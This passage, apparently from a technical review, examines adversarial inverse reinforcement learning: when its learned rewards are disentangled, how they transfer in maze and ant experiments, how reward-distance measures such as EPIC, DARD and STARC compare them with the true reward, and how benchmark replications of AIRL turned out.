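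They had noticed that a reward from the end of training is hard to optimise from scratch. The discriminator is trained mostly on the latest policy's mistakes, so the reward can lose the signal that corrected earlier ones. To reduce this problem, they also trained the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations, which they describe as a partial remedy.

### When the split is unique

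In principle, g could absorb any potential meant for h, so the split needs a proof. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled*, with respect to the ground-truth reward and a set of dynamics, if the two rewards have the same entropy-regularized optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. The state-action reward at the fork is disentangled if the set contains only the original doors, but not if it also includes the swapped doors.

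The main theorem about AIRL assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic, and that training has reached the optimum. It also requires the *decomposability condition*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is also linked to Z. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other. Under these assumptions, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expert's soft value function plus a constant.

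The proof is short. At the optimum f equals the advantage, so for every possible transition from s to s'

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

Let e(s) = h(s) − V(s) be the error in the potential. Rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) = e(s) − γe(s')

The left side depends only on s, so e(s') must be the same for every state s' that can follow s. Linked states therefore have equal errors. If all states are linked, the error is a constant c, and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

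The fork fails the decomposability condition. L and R are linked because F leads to both, but no state leads both to F and to another cell, so the error at F is unconstrained and g(F) can take any value. A learned reward with g(F) = 10 would fully explain the expert's behaviour. This is harmless while every episode passes through F exactly once. But in a new environment where the agent can wait at F, it would collect 10 for each step of waiting and might never choose a door.

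If the expert could wait at F during training, F would lead to itself as well as to L and R, which would fix g(F) relative to g(L) and g(R). Fu and colleagues note that adding such a self-transition to every state is enough if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. They say that all the environments in their experiments meet the condition.

The leftover constant (1 − γ)c can change the optimal policy only when the agent can end an episode early.

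Stochastic dynamics cause more trouble. f depends on the sampled next state through h(s'), but the expert's log π(a | s) does not, so the discriminator cannot reach 1/2 on every transition. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

They also state a more general theorem about any state-only reward that explains the expert, whichever algorithm found it, without restricting it to deterministic dynamics. The proof has a gap for stochastic dynamics. They show that the average error over next states is the same for every action, and conclude that the error is the same at every next state. This doesn't follow, because an action that leads with equal probability to a state with error 1 or a state with error −1 has the same average error as an action that always leads to a state with error 0. Stochastic environments need a stronger condition, on the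 rank of a matrix of transition probabilities, and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) approaches the problem through random matrix theory.

A converse theorem explains why Fu and colleagues insist on state-only rewards. If the true reward is state-only and a learned reward has the same optimal policy under all possible dynamics, the learned reward must be state-only too. Their proof uses an example similar to the fork. The agent moves from S to A or B and then back, receiving +1 for each return from A and −1 for each return from B. Moving these rewards one step earlier, onto the choice made at S, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But if the two choices then swap destinations, an agent that follows the moved rewards always goes to B and receives −1 under the original reward on every round trip.

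This is a demanding standard, since "all possible dynamics" includes every rearrangement of the doors. A weaker standard could be enough for someone who only expects a wall to move. The theorem also does not help when the true reward penalizes actions, for example for the energy a motor uses, because no g(s) can equal such a reward.

### Random environments with 16 states

Fu and colleagues first tested the theory in environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where they could inspect the whole reward. They drew the transition probabilities at random. Any action in state 0 earned a reward of 1, actions in all other states earned 0, and each episode began in state 1. They stored rewards and policies as tables and computed the policies by soft value iteration, so poor neural-network training could not affect the result.

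State-only AIRL recovered the true reward once the rewards were shifted to the same mean. State-action AIRL recovered a shaped reward that looks like the advantage. When policies were retrained under a new set of transition probabilities, the state-only reward produced an optimal policy, while the state-action reward produced one only marginally better than choosing actions uniformly at random. These environments are stochastic, so the success goes slightly beyond the theorem, which assumes deterministic dynamics. However, random dynamics are a favourable case. Each state's four actions lead to four unrelated mixtures of next states, so coincidences like the gamble above hardly ever occur.

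econirl's *AIRL*, the documentation page of a software package that estimates rewards from recorded choices, gives exact errors for a later test of the same size. The test used a synthetic environment with 16 states and 4 actions, built to meet the theorem's state-only condition. The program had 24,000 observations and knew the transition probabilities. After 150 rounds, the policy's total variation from the true one was 0.006, meaning that about 0.6% of the probability was assigned to different actions. The normalised error of the reward was about 0.10. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the behaviour was almost exact, while the reward still had a visible error under nearly ideal conditions.

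The same page lists small losses under changed transitions, 0.0038 in one case. These figures come from running the fixed policy in the changed environment, so they are little evidence of whether retraining on the reward there would produce a good policy.

### The shifted wall and the disabled ant

Two larger experiments by Fu and colleagues became the standard transfer tests for deep IRL.

In the maze task, a point moves in two dimensions towards a goal behind a wall. The way round the wall is on the left during training and on the right during the test. An agent that has only learned the old route runs into the wall.

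The other task is to move a four-legged ant forward. For the test, the researchers disabled and shrank its two front legs. The original policy makes the ant run sideways. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) explain in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the disabled ant cannot move that way and has to turn first. A reward that describes the old gait is therefore useless for the disabled ant.

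The table gives mean returns over five runs, measured with the ground-truth reward in the changed environment.

| Method | Learned reward | Shifted wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state-action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy moved over unchanged | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
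| RL on the ground-truth reward | none | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL scored within 0.4 of TRPO trained on the true reward. State-action AIRL scored −31.2, close to the −29.9 of a GAIL policy that was never retrained. This is consistent with a learned reward of roughly log π_E, which leads a new policy back to the old route.

State-only AIRL was the only method that got the disabled ant moving forwards. Fu, Luo and Levine write on their project page that the ant turns around and crawls backwards. The expert never demonstrated this gait, so the learned reward must contain some information about the goal beyond the expert's movements. But the ant's score of 130.3 is only 41% of the 315.5 achieved with the true reward. Fu and colleagues write that their state-only rewards lead to "optimal or near-optimal behavior" in changed environments, which fits the maze results much better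 than the ant results.

The GAIL row isn't directly comparable with the AIRL rows, because Fu and colleagues moved GAIL's policy to the new environment without further training but gave every AIRL policy a full RL run there. The GAIL row shows that the old behaviour fails after the change, but it doesn't test GAIL's discriminator as a reward. The two versions of AIRL make a cleaner comparison, because both were retrained and they differ mainly in whether the reward takes the action as an input.

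GAN-GCL's failure is also weak evidence about shaping. Its state-only version did no better than its state-action version. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor learning in the original task, and suggest the method could learn disentangled rewards if it learned well at all.

Other researchers have obtained similar scores for state-only AIRL. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports −8.87 on the maze and 111.7 on the ant. Qureshi and colleagues measured −8.07 and 175.5, against −4.98 and 432.7 for the true reward, so their ant also reached 41% of the true-reward return. Fu and colleagues had used a linear function for g, which may itself have helped transfer because it leaves little room for a complicated wrong reward. Qureshi and colleagues got the same percentage using a reward network with two hidden layers, which is some evidence that transfer does not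 depend on the linear form.

State-action AIRL did less badly in their experiments, scoring −19.3 on the maze and 46.1 on the ant. So there is a real gap between the two versions, but its size varies between implementations.

The maze result is also less dependable than its average suggests. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) reports that plain AIRL, without a penalty on the discriminator's gradients, sometimes overfitted and failed to transfer to a flipped version of the same maze. In a maze with two internal walls, plain AIRL was too unstable to learn a meaningful reward. Researchers later compared learned maze rewards directly with the true reward.

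### What the state-only restriction costs

Fu and colleagues also tested AIRL as an imitation method, without changing the environment. They gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations from a TRPO-trained expert and measured the generator policy's return, again averaged over five runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
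| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

State-action AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. Ho and Ermon had argued that learning a reward first is an indirect way to imitate and takes a lot of computation, but here it did not reduce performance. GAN-GCL came close to the expert only on Pendulum, the simplest task, and scored barely above random on Swimmer.

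The state-only row shows how much imitation performance AIRL loses in exchange for rewards that transfer. The restriction barely lowers the return on Swimmer, but on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, it cuts the return from 1,839.8 to 891.9. On a scale where the random policy is 0% and the expert 100%, that is a fall from 101% to 67%. AIRL's two main results, matching GAIL at imitation and learning rewards that transfer to a changed environment, therefore come from different versions of the algorithm. The version that matches GAIL produces rewards that fail when the environment changes.

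Qureshi and colleagues attribute the loss to the ground-truth reward. Rewards for running robots normally include a penalty for large torques, which a state-only g cannot represent because it depends on the action. The potential h cannot make up the difference when two actions lead to the same next state. Suppose one of the two uses more torque and incurs an extra penalty of 1. When choosing between them, the expert takes the lower-torque action 73% of the time. But f has the same value for both, because s and s' are the same, so a policy trained on f plus the entropy bonus takes each half the time. On a simulated robot, different torques usually lead to slightly different states, so the potential can account for part of the penalty. This is probably why the Half-Cheetah still runs.

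In their own experiments, with 20 demonstrations, the state-only restriction reduced performance far more. State-only AIRL scored 121 on Half-Cheetah, against 1,826 for the state-action version, and 271 on the Ant, against 646. Performance drops most on Half-Cheetah in both papers, but the size of the drop differs widely.

The missing penalty may also explain why the disabled ant reaches only 41% of the attainable return. Qureshi and colleagues saw ants trained on the state-only reward move aggressively and sometimes flip over after a few steps, as expected when the reward does not penalize torque. If so, the ant test falls outside the theorem it was meant to illustrate, because the theorem requires a ground-truth reward that does not depend on the action. Another possible cause is that an intact ant running sideways never visits the postures of a two-legged crawl, so its demonstrations provide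 little information about their value. A single return is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

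## Testing AIRL's maze rewards directly against the truth

Gleave and colleagues tested AIRL's learned reward in AIRL's own point maze by training a new policy on it and by measuring its EPIC distance from the true reward. Using both tests helps distinguish a bad learned reward from poor training of the new policy. AIRL did badly on both, although Fu and colleagues had reported near-perfect transfer in the same maze.

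### How the EPIC distance works

EPIC stands for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison". The calculation first converts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for every potential-shaped version of that reward:

C(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[γ · r(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − γ · r(S, A, S')]

Here S and S' are two states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action. The term r(s, A, S') averages the reward for leaving s. If r includes shaping, this average contains −Φ(s), so subtracting it cancels the −Φ(s) in the first term. The average for leaving s' cancels γΦ(s') in the same way. The last term is a constant that centres the result.

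The earlier path from S to M to G, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 5 at M, can serve as a check. Every move except M to G has a true reward of 0. The averages cover all nine ordered pairs of states.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for S to M | 0 | 4.5 |
| Reward for M to G | 1 | −4 |
| Average for leaving S | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average for leaving M | 0.333 | −3.167 |
| Average for leaving G | 0 | 1.5 |
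| Average over all moves | 0.111 | −0.056 |
| Canonical value, S to M | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Canonical value, M to G | 0.567 | 0.567 |

For the shaped move from S to M, the sum is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3.167) − 1.5 − 0.9 × (−0.056) = 0.2.

The second step correlates the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and turns the correlation ρ into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

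Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward does not change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. On the three-state path, a reward that wrongly gives 1 for moving from S to M, and nothing for reaching G, is at distance 0.70 from the true one if all nine moves are weighted equally.

Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards in a three-by-three grid, Path and Cliff, that a retraining test could wrongly treat as the same. When moves always succeed, both rewards have the same optimal policy, which is to go along the middle row. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff is to take the top row instead, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into cells with a penalty of 4. Gleave and colleagues found an EPIC distance of 0.27 between the two rewards, even in the version without slipping.

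### What a small distance guarantees

For a learned reward at EPIC distance D from the ground-truth reward r, the bound on lost return is:

loss ≤ 16 · K · ‖r‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖r‖ is the size of the ground-truth reward. K must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its probability in the coverage distribution is at least the probability that either reward's optimal policy makes that transition at any given time step. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds. The dynamics affect the bound only through K, so the bound also applies to an altered maze, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions the optimal policies make there.

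The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, a reward of size 1 and a distance of 0.036, which is among the best results below, the bound allows a loss of about 57 even if K = 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 100. K is usually much larger than 1. With uniform coverage in an environment of 16 states and 4 actions, Gleave and colleagues guarantee only that K is at most 1,024. The theorem guarantees that the loss shrinks to zero as the distance does, but experiments are needed to determine whether a distance of 0.05 or 0.5 predicts a good policy.

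There is no matching lower bound. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return, so even a policy trained on the opposite of the true reward does as well as any other.

### Correlating returns instead

A simpler comparison is to score the same episodes with both rewards and correlate the returns. Gleave and colleagues call this episode return correlation (ERC) and convert the correlation into a distance with the same formula. It works if all episodes share a starting state and a final state, because shaping then adds the same constant to every return.

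When the starting state varies, shaping can move the distance to almost any value between 0 and 1. Suppose half the episodes start in X and half in Y, and two unrelated rewards both include shaping with a large positive potential at X. Every episode that starts in X then has a much lower return under both rewards, so the returns are strongly correlated and the distance falls towards 0. If one reward has a large positive potential at X and the other a large negative one, the distance rises towards 1, even when the two rewards are equivalent.

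The problem showed up in a small task where a point moves along a line towards the origin from a random start. ERC gave a distance of 0.56 between a sparse reward and its shaped version, while EPIC gave a distance below 0.001. ERC did have one advantage on Hopper, where it gave lower distances to pairs of running and backflipping rewards that favoured the same direction. EPIC gave every pair of running and backflipping rewards a distance of around 0.71.

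The main practical attraction of EPIC over retraining is speed. For the task on the line, a rough EPIC calculation compared 25 pairs of rewards in 17 seconds. Training three PPO policies for each of the five rewards would have taken about four hours. (PPO is an RL algorithm similar to TRPO.)

### The maze experiment

Gleave and colleagues trained nine PPO experts on the maze's ground-truth reward and gave AIRL 100,000 steps of behaviour from the best one. They ran both the state-only and state-action versions of AIRL. For comparison, they also learned two rewards by easier methods. They trained one network by regression on the correct reward for each transition, and another on pairs of short trajectory segments labelled by which segment had the higher ground-truth return.

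They then froze each reward, used it to train nine new policies in the training maze and nine in a version with the wall moved, and measured the policies' returns with the ground-truth reward. They calculated the EPIC distances from three sets of trajectories, all recorded in the training maze. One set came from a random policy, one from the expert, and one from a mixture that occasionally switched between the two.

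| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

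The generator policies scored −5.43 in the state-only run and −5.05 in the state-action run, about as good as policies trained on the ground-truth reward. New policies trained on the frozen rewards from these runs scored −27.3 and −30.7, even though the maze was unchanged. The generator scores alone are therefore not enough to show that AIRL solved the maze. Failure in the original maze is more basic than poor transfer, because a reward that merely encoded the old route should still have worked there.

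The nine policies trained on the state-only reward had almost identical average returns, with a 95% interval that rounds to −27.3 at both ends. Bad luck in training would probably have made the returns vary more. It looks as though the learned reward favoured something other than reaching the goal, and PPO reliably found it. PPO also did well in both mazes on the ground-truth, regression and preference rewards, so it was strong enough for the task.

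The distances support the same conclusion. A distance of 0.572 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 with the canonical ground-truth reward, and 0.776 to a correlation of about −0.2. The regression reward's correlation is above 0.99. The four learned rewards rank in the same order by ERC under random trajectories.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator policy makes, but not on those an untrained policy makes. The table only partly supports this. The state-action reward's distance from the truth was 0.930 on the expert's own trajectories, which is larger than on random ones. But the canonical form averages over actions and states that the expert would never combine, so this figure doesn't isolate the expert's transitions.

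Comparing AIRL with the other two methods is unfair to AIRL. The regression network trained on 10 million steps labelled with the true reward, whereas AIRL never saw a reward. The regression and preference networks also drew their training data from the same distributions that the researchers used to calculate the distance. The comparison is still useful as a control because it shows that a network with two layers of 32 units can represent the maze's reward and that PPO can optimise the learned reward.

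### Could the set-up explain the conflict with the original result?

In the original experiment, state-only AIRL came within 0.4 of the true-reward return after the wall moved, but here it fell short by about 16. Although the tasks are nominally the same, the experiments differ in several ways.

Gleave and colleagues used an existing open-source version of AIRL instead of the original code. They kept its default settings, except that they trained for longer, for a million steps, but they tuned the settings for regression and preferences. They used PPO as the RL algorithm, whereas Fu and colleagues used TRPO. Their learned reward was a network with two hidden layers, not a linear function. Their list of AIRL settings does not include training the discriminator on samples from earlier policies, which was Fu and colleagues' partial remedy for final rewards that are hard to optimise from scratch.

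Some of these differences are unlikely to be the cause. A hundred thousand steps is a lot of demonstration data for a point in a maze. Qureshi and colleagues also used a two-layer reward network, and their state-only reward transferred well. PPO learned the maze during retraining, though it might still have produced a worse reward than TRPO when used inside AIRL. The most plausible remaining explanations are the implementation, with its untuned settings, and chance.

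Chance could have affected the result a good deal, because each version of AIRL was judged on one learned reward, which was frozen and used to train all nine policies behind its average. The researchers ran AIRL five times because its results varied so much, and kept the run with the highest ground-truth return, which they note favours AIRL. But that return was probably the generator policy's. If so, choosing the run this way may have done little to select a better reward, since good generator policies here came with very bad rewards.

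Gleave and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time, and they say they aimed to evaluate distance measures, not reward-learning algorithms. Their experiment doesn't refute the original transfer result, but it shows that a standard AIRL implementation, given plenty of data and a competent RL algorithm, can match the expert and still return a reward that is useless for training, even in the maze where AIRL learned it.

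### A reward built to fool the distance

The same paper includes a reward called Mirage, designed to make the paper's own method fail. It equals the ground-truth reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

The EPIC distance from Mirage to the ground truth is 0.017 under random trajectories, half that of the regression reward, and 0.00005 under the expert's trajectories. Policies trained on Mirage nevertheless scored −30.4, as badly as those trained on AIRL's state-action reward. A random policy rarely reaches the false goal and the expert does not go there, so neither sample contains the transitions where the two rewards disagree. The mixture of random and expert behaviour does reach the false goal, and the distance rises to 0.397.

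Gleave and colleagues note that any test which treats the reward as a black box, including retraining, is informative only about the transitions it visits. Retraining still has an advantage over EPIC, because an RL algorithm searches for high reward and so tends to find the places where a learned reward is too high. EPIC averages over a sample chosen in advance, and a small region can determine the policy while hardly affecting that average.

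Mirage shows that a small distance can be misleading, but AIRL's distances in the maze were large. The researchers also tried four deliberately unsuitable samples, such as one confined to a tiny square that excludes the goal. They write that the ranking of the learned rewards changed in only one of the four, but their figures show a second change, where the AIRL rewards swapped places on a sample from a policy that heads for the wrong corner. On the sample from the tiny square, even the regression reward had a distance of 0.705.

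### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

The canonical form pairs states at random, so it requires the learned reward's value for moves that no agent can make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Training never includes such moves, so the reward network's output for them is arbitrary.

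In the three-state path, a wrong output for one impossible move can reverse the order of the two possible steps' canonical values. Suppose a network has learned the shaped reward but outputs 0 instead of 4.5 for the impossible move from G back to M. The canonical value of S to M rises from 0.2 to 0.65, and that of M to G falls from 0.567 to −0.333, even though the network's values for both steps are still correct.

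Wulfe and colleagues propose the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD), which keeps the correlation step but draws the next states from a model of the dynamics. The reward for leaving s is averaged only over states the agent could reach from s in one step, and likewise for s'. Potential shaping still cancels. The final term can include pairs of states that the agent can't move between in one step, but these pairs are close to real transitions.

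DARD was tested in two simulated tasks, Reacher and one in which an agent crosses a room while avoiding bouncing balls. One of the rewards was correct on possible transitions and pure noise on impossible ones. The distances below were computed from random behaviour, and the returns come from policies trained on each reward.

| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
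| Bouncing balls | Noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible moves | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

On the bouncing balls task, EPIC gave distances near 0.7 to learned rewards that trained good policies. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained the regression network on impossible moves, its EPIC distance dropped to 0.014, which confirms that those moves caused the large distance. However, they had chosen input features for this task that make the problem worse. On Reacher, EPIC placed the reward that trained a much worse policy slightly closer to the true reward. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but its distances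 of 0.050 and 0.064 give little indication that one policy's return is less than half the other's.

This objection probably does not explain AIRL's large distances in the maze, because it applies to networks that take the current and next state together as input. AIRL's learned reward depends on the state, or on the state and the action, and an agent can try any action in any state. Its potential network h takes one state at a time, and the canonical form cancels h anyway. The calculation therefore never gives AIRL's networks an impossible input.

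DARD is also hard to use for this comparison. Wulfe and colleagues found it poorly suited to the point maze because each step barely moves the agent and the reward hardly changes between neighbouring transitions. Subtracting the neighbours' average then leaves mostly noise. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay about the same after the comparison, so it is not robust to the changes in dynamics that transfer experiments are meant to test.

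### STARC: bounding the loss from both sides

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, raise more theoretical objections, one of which concerns the size of the reward, ‖r‖, in EPIC's bound. This size can be enormous even when no policy can gain or lose much. For example, two rewards might share a huge value on a transition the agent can never make and be opposites everywhere else. If the calculation includes that transition, the shared value dominates the correlation and the EPIC distance is close to 0, although the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues argue that a useful bound should compare the loss with the range between the best and worst achievable returns, and they prove that EPIC gives no such bound.

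EPIC can also be too strict. Like DARD, it can treat two rewards as different even when they rank all policies the same way. Changing the reward of an impossible transition doesn't affect the ranking, and neither does moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other has the same effect on every policy as a reward of 1 in both.

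STARC is a family of distances that removes these differences too. One member uses the canonical form

C(s, a) = E[r(s, a, S') + γV(S') − V(s)]

where S' now follows the dynamics, and V is the value function of any fixed policy, such as a random one, under the reward r. The calculation divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the difference between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Up to constant factors, it also bounds the worst-case loss from above and below. For DARD, they point out that nobody has proved a bound on the loss at all.

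They compared 223 distance measures in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, using 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. Measuring size and difference by absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The random rewards in this test may not have the kinds of errors that neural networks make.

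The distance estimates are much rougher in continuous environments. On Reacher, the method put five hand-written rewards in the expected order, but it estimated a distance of 0.90 between the ground-truth reward and a shaped version of it, when the correct distance was 0. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71. A researcher who got an estimate of 0.9 for a learned reward therefore could not tell whether it was equivalent to the ground truth.

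In theory, state-action AIRL converges to the expert's log-probabilities, which in a deterministic maze rank policies just as the true reward does. Their STARC distance from the true reward is therefore 0 in the training maze, but not after the wall moves. EPIC requires equivalence under all dynamics, so its distance would be positive even before the wall moves. This stricter requirement might explain part of the state-action reward's EPIC distance of 0.776. It can't explain all of it, because a reward with a STARC distance of 0 would have trained good policies in the original maze, and this one did not.

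### Looking inside learned rewards

All these distances require the ground-truth reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* instead examines the learned network to work out what it responds to. Its networks learned by regression on an expert's transitions, not by IRL. Regression should be easier than inferring a reward from behaviour alone.

In a simple grid, the agent had to reach a goal block that appeared in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. The network received images of the grid before and after each move. The researchers computed a *saliency map*, which shows how much a small change to each pixel changes the network's output. The output was sensitive almost entirely to pixels in the second image. That was odd, because the true rule uses the first image to find the goal and the second to see whether the agent is on it.

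They guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if not. This shortcut is always right in training, where there is only one goal and the agent hides it by covering it. They then tested the guess on made-up images. The output was close to 1 when the goal was deleted, close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them, and negative when there were many goals.

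Despite its distorted outputs, this reward still produced good behaviour in a modified grid with two goals, where covering a goal remained the only way to make it disappear. The researchers point out that an object that removed all the goals would attract the agent and leave it with a true return of 0.

The reward network for the Atari game Seaquest also learned a shortcut. A saliency map, made this time by blurring parts of the screen, showed that the network relied mostly on the score display. The displayed score changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the network only had to detect a change in the digits. In Breakout the displayed score updates one step later, too late to help, and the network tracked the ball instead. Hiding the score made the learned reward much noisier in Seaquest but didn't change it in Breakout.

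| Game | Score display | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | hidden | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | hidden | 934 | 540 |

The Seaquest policy earned 41% of the true-reward return with the score shown and 58% with it hidden, so the learned reward did not do relatively worse without its main input. The saliency map correctly identified what the network depended on but was a poor predictor of how well a new policy would do. The researchers make the same criticism of their method, because a map gives equal weight to all changes in output. Some large changes, such as doubling every reward, don't affect the best policy, while some small ones reverse it.

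Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, examined a reward learned with AIRL. They trained a PPO expert on a known reward in a grid representing a burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire, and gave AIRL 1,000 of the expert's trajectories. Their method takes part of a trajectory, searches for an alternative that starts in the same state, and shows the average learned reward of each. A user might see, for instance, that the reward drops when the agent walks past a person without helping.

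A second neural network took the place of a human user. After training on these pairs, it predicted the learned reward of new trajectories better than before, though not perfectly. The score measures how well the second network predicted AIRL's reward, so it could be high even if AIRL had recovered the wrong reward.

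## Replications in a shared library and on Atari games

AIRL's rewards failed in the point maze, but the researchers had not tuned that implementation's settings, so the code rather than the method could have caused the failure. The most systematic tests of other implementations come from imitation, an open-source Python library with seven algorithms for learning rewards or copying behaviour. In the 2022 paper *IMITATION*, Gleave and colleagues explain that small coding details can greatly change an algorithm's results, so researchers who compare a new method with a poor implementation of an old one may report an improvement that isn't real.

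### The 2022 benchmark

In the library, GAIL and AIRL share most of their training code and differ only in the discriminator, which makes the comparison fairer than one between two separate programs. Gleave and colleagues ran each algorithm five times on five simulated robots and measured the return of the learned policy. They also tested DAgger, which repeatedly collects the expert's actions in the states the learner reaches.

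| Policy | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |
| Expert | 2,408 | 3,465 | 2,631 | 298 | 2,673 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 3,010 | 2,671 | 294 | 2,643 |
| AIRL | −110 | 3,444 | 2,675 | 276 | 722 |
| Cloning | 1,953 | 3,446 | 2,243 | 283 | 2,512 |
| DAgger | 2,321 | 4,172 | 442 | 289 | 2,669 |

GAIL covered at least about 88% of the gap between the random policy and the expert on every robot. AIRL matched the expert on Half-Cheetah and Hopper and came close on Swimmer, but it reached only 28% on Walker and 9% on Ant. Behavioural cloning did far better than AIRL on both, so the demonstrations probably contained enough information to imitate the expert.

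Fu and colleagues' AIRL paper reported good imitation on an Ant, but Gleave and colleagues note that it used a custom version of that robot, while the library's benchmark builds on the standard one. The AIRL paper has no results for Walker, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may perform badly there.

None of these figures measures the learned reward, although the library makes it fairly easy to test that reward by retraining. The imitation documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* describes how to get the reward network without its shaping term after training.

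### Tuned settings change which robots AIRL fails on

The first stable version of the imitation library came out on 31 October 2023 with tuned settings and new benchmark results (*Release Notes*, 2023). The library's *Benchmark Summary* gives AIRL's scores over ten runs on updated versions of the same robots.

| Robot | 2022, share of expert | Newer return | Standard deviation | Newer share of expert |
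|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 9% | 2,486 | 533 | 98% |
| Half-Cheetah | 99% | 938 | 805 | 63% |
| Hopper | 102% | 184 | 93 | 92% |
| Swimmer | 93% | 287 | 8 | 97% |

AIRL now almost matches the expert on Ant, so the standard Ant environment was probably not the main obstacle in 2022. The old settings are a more likely cause, though the environment's version number also changed. On Walker, AIRL's average return rose from 722 to 1,155, with a standard deviation of 660. On Half-Cheetah, it fell from matching the expert to 63% of the expert's return, and its returns varied enormously between runs.

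AIRL's normalised score of 0.92 on Hopper looks good only because the expert it is measured against had hardly learned the task. A standard deviation of 93.3 in return corresponds to 0.373 on the normalised scale, so the gap between the random policy and the expert must be about 93.3 / 0.373 = 250. AIRL's return of 184 is 92% of the way across that gap, which puts the expert at roughly 204, compared with 2,631 for the 2022 expert. The same calculation puts the newer Half-Cheetah expert at about 1,670, less than half the earlier one's return.

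Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, based their AIRL and GAIL baselines partly on the library's code and supplied 1,000 expert trajectories. AIRL's best return on Walker was 3,624, against 4,521 for the expert. On the double pendulum, where a cart balances two linked poles, AIRL scored only 355, while GAIL scored 9,324 and the expert 9,357. AIRL has therefore done poorly on a different benchmark each time, failing on Ant, falling well short of its expert on Half-Cheetah, and failing on the double pendulum. These results look more like sensitivity to settings than difficulty with any particular robot.

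The library has changed little since. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source software, lists small fixes in version 1.0.1 in *Recent Releases of imitation*. It recorded the last code update on 7 January 2025 and 95 open issues at the end of August 2025. The developers had not archived the project by then, but it doesn't seem to have been very active.

### Environments that leak less about the reward

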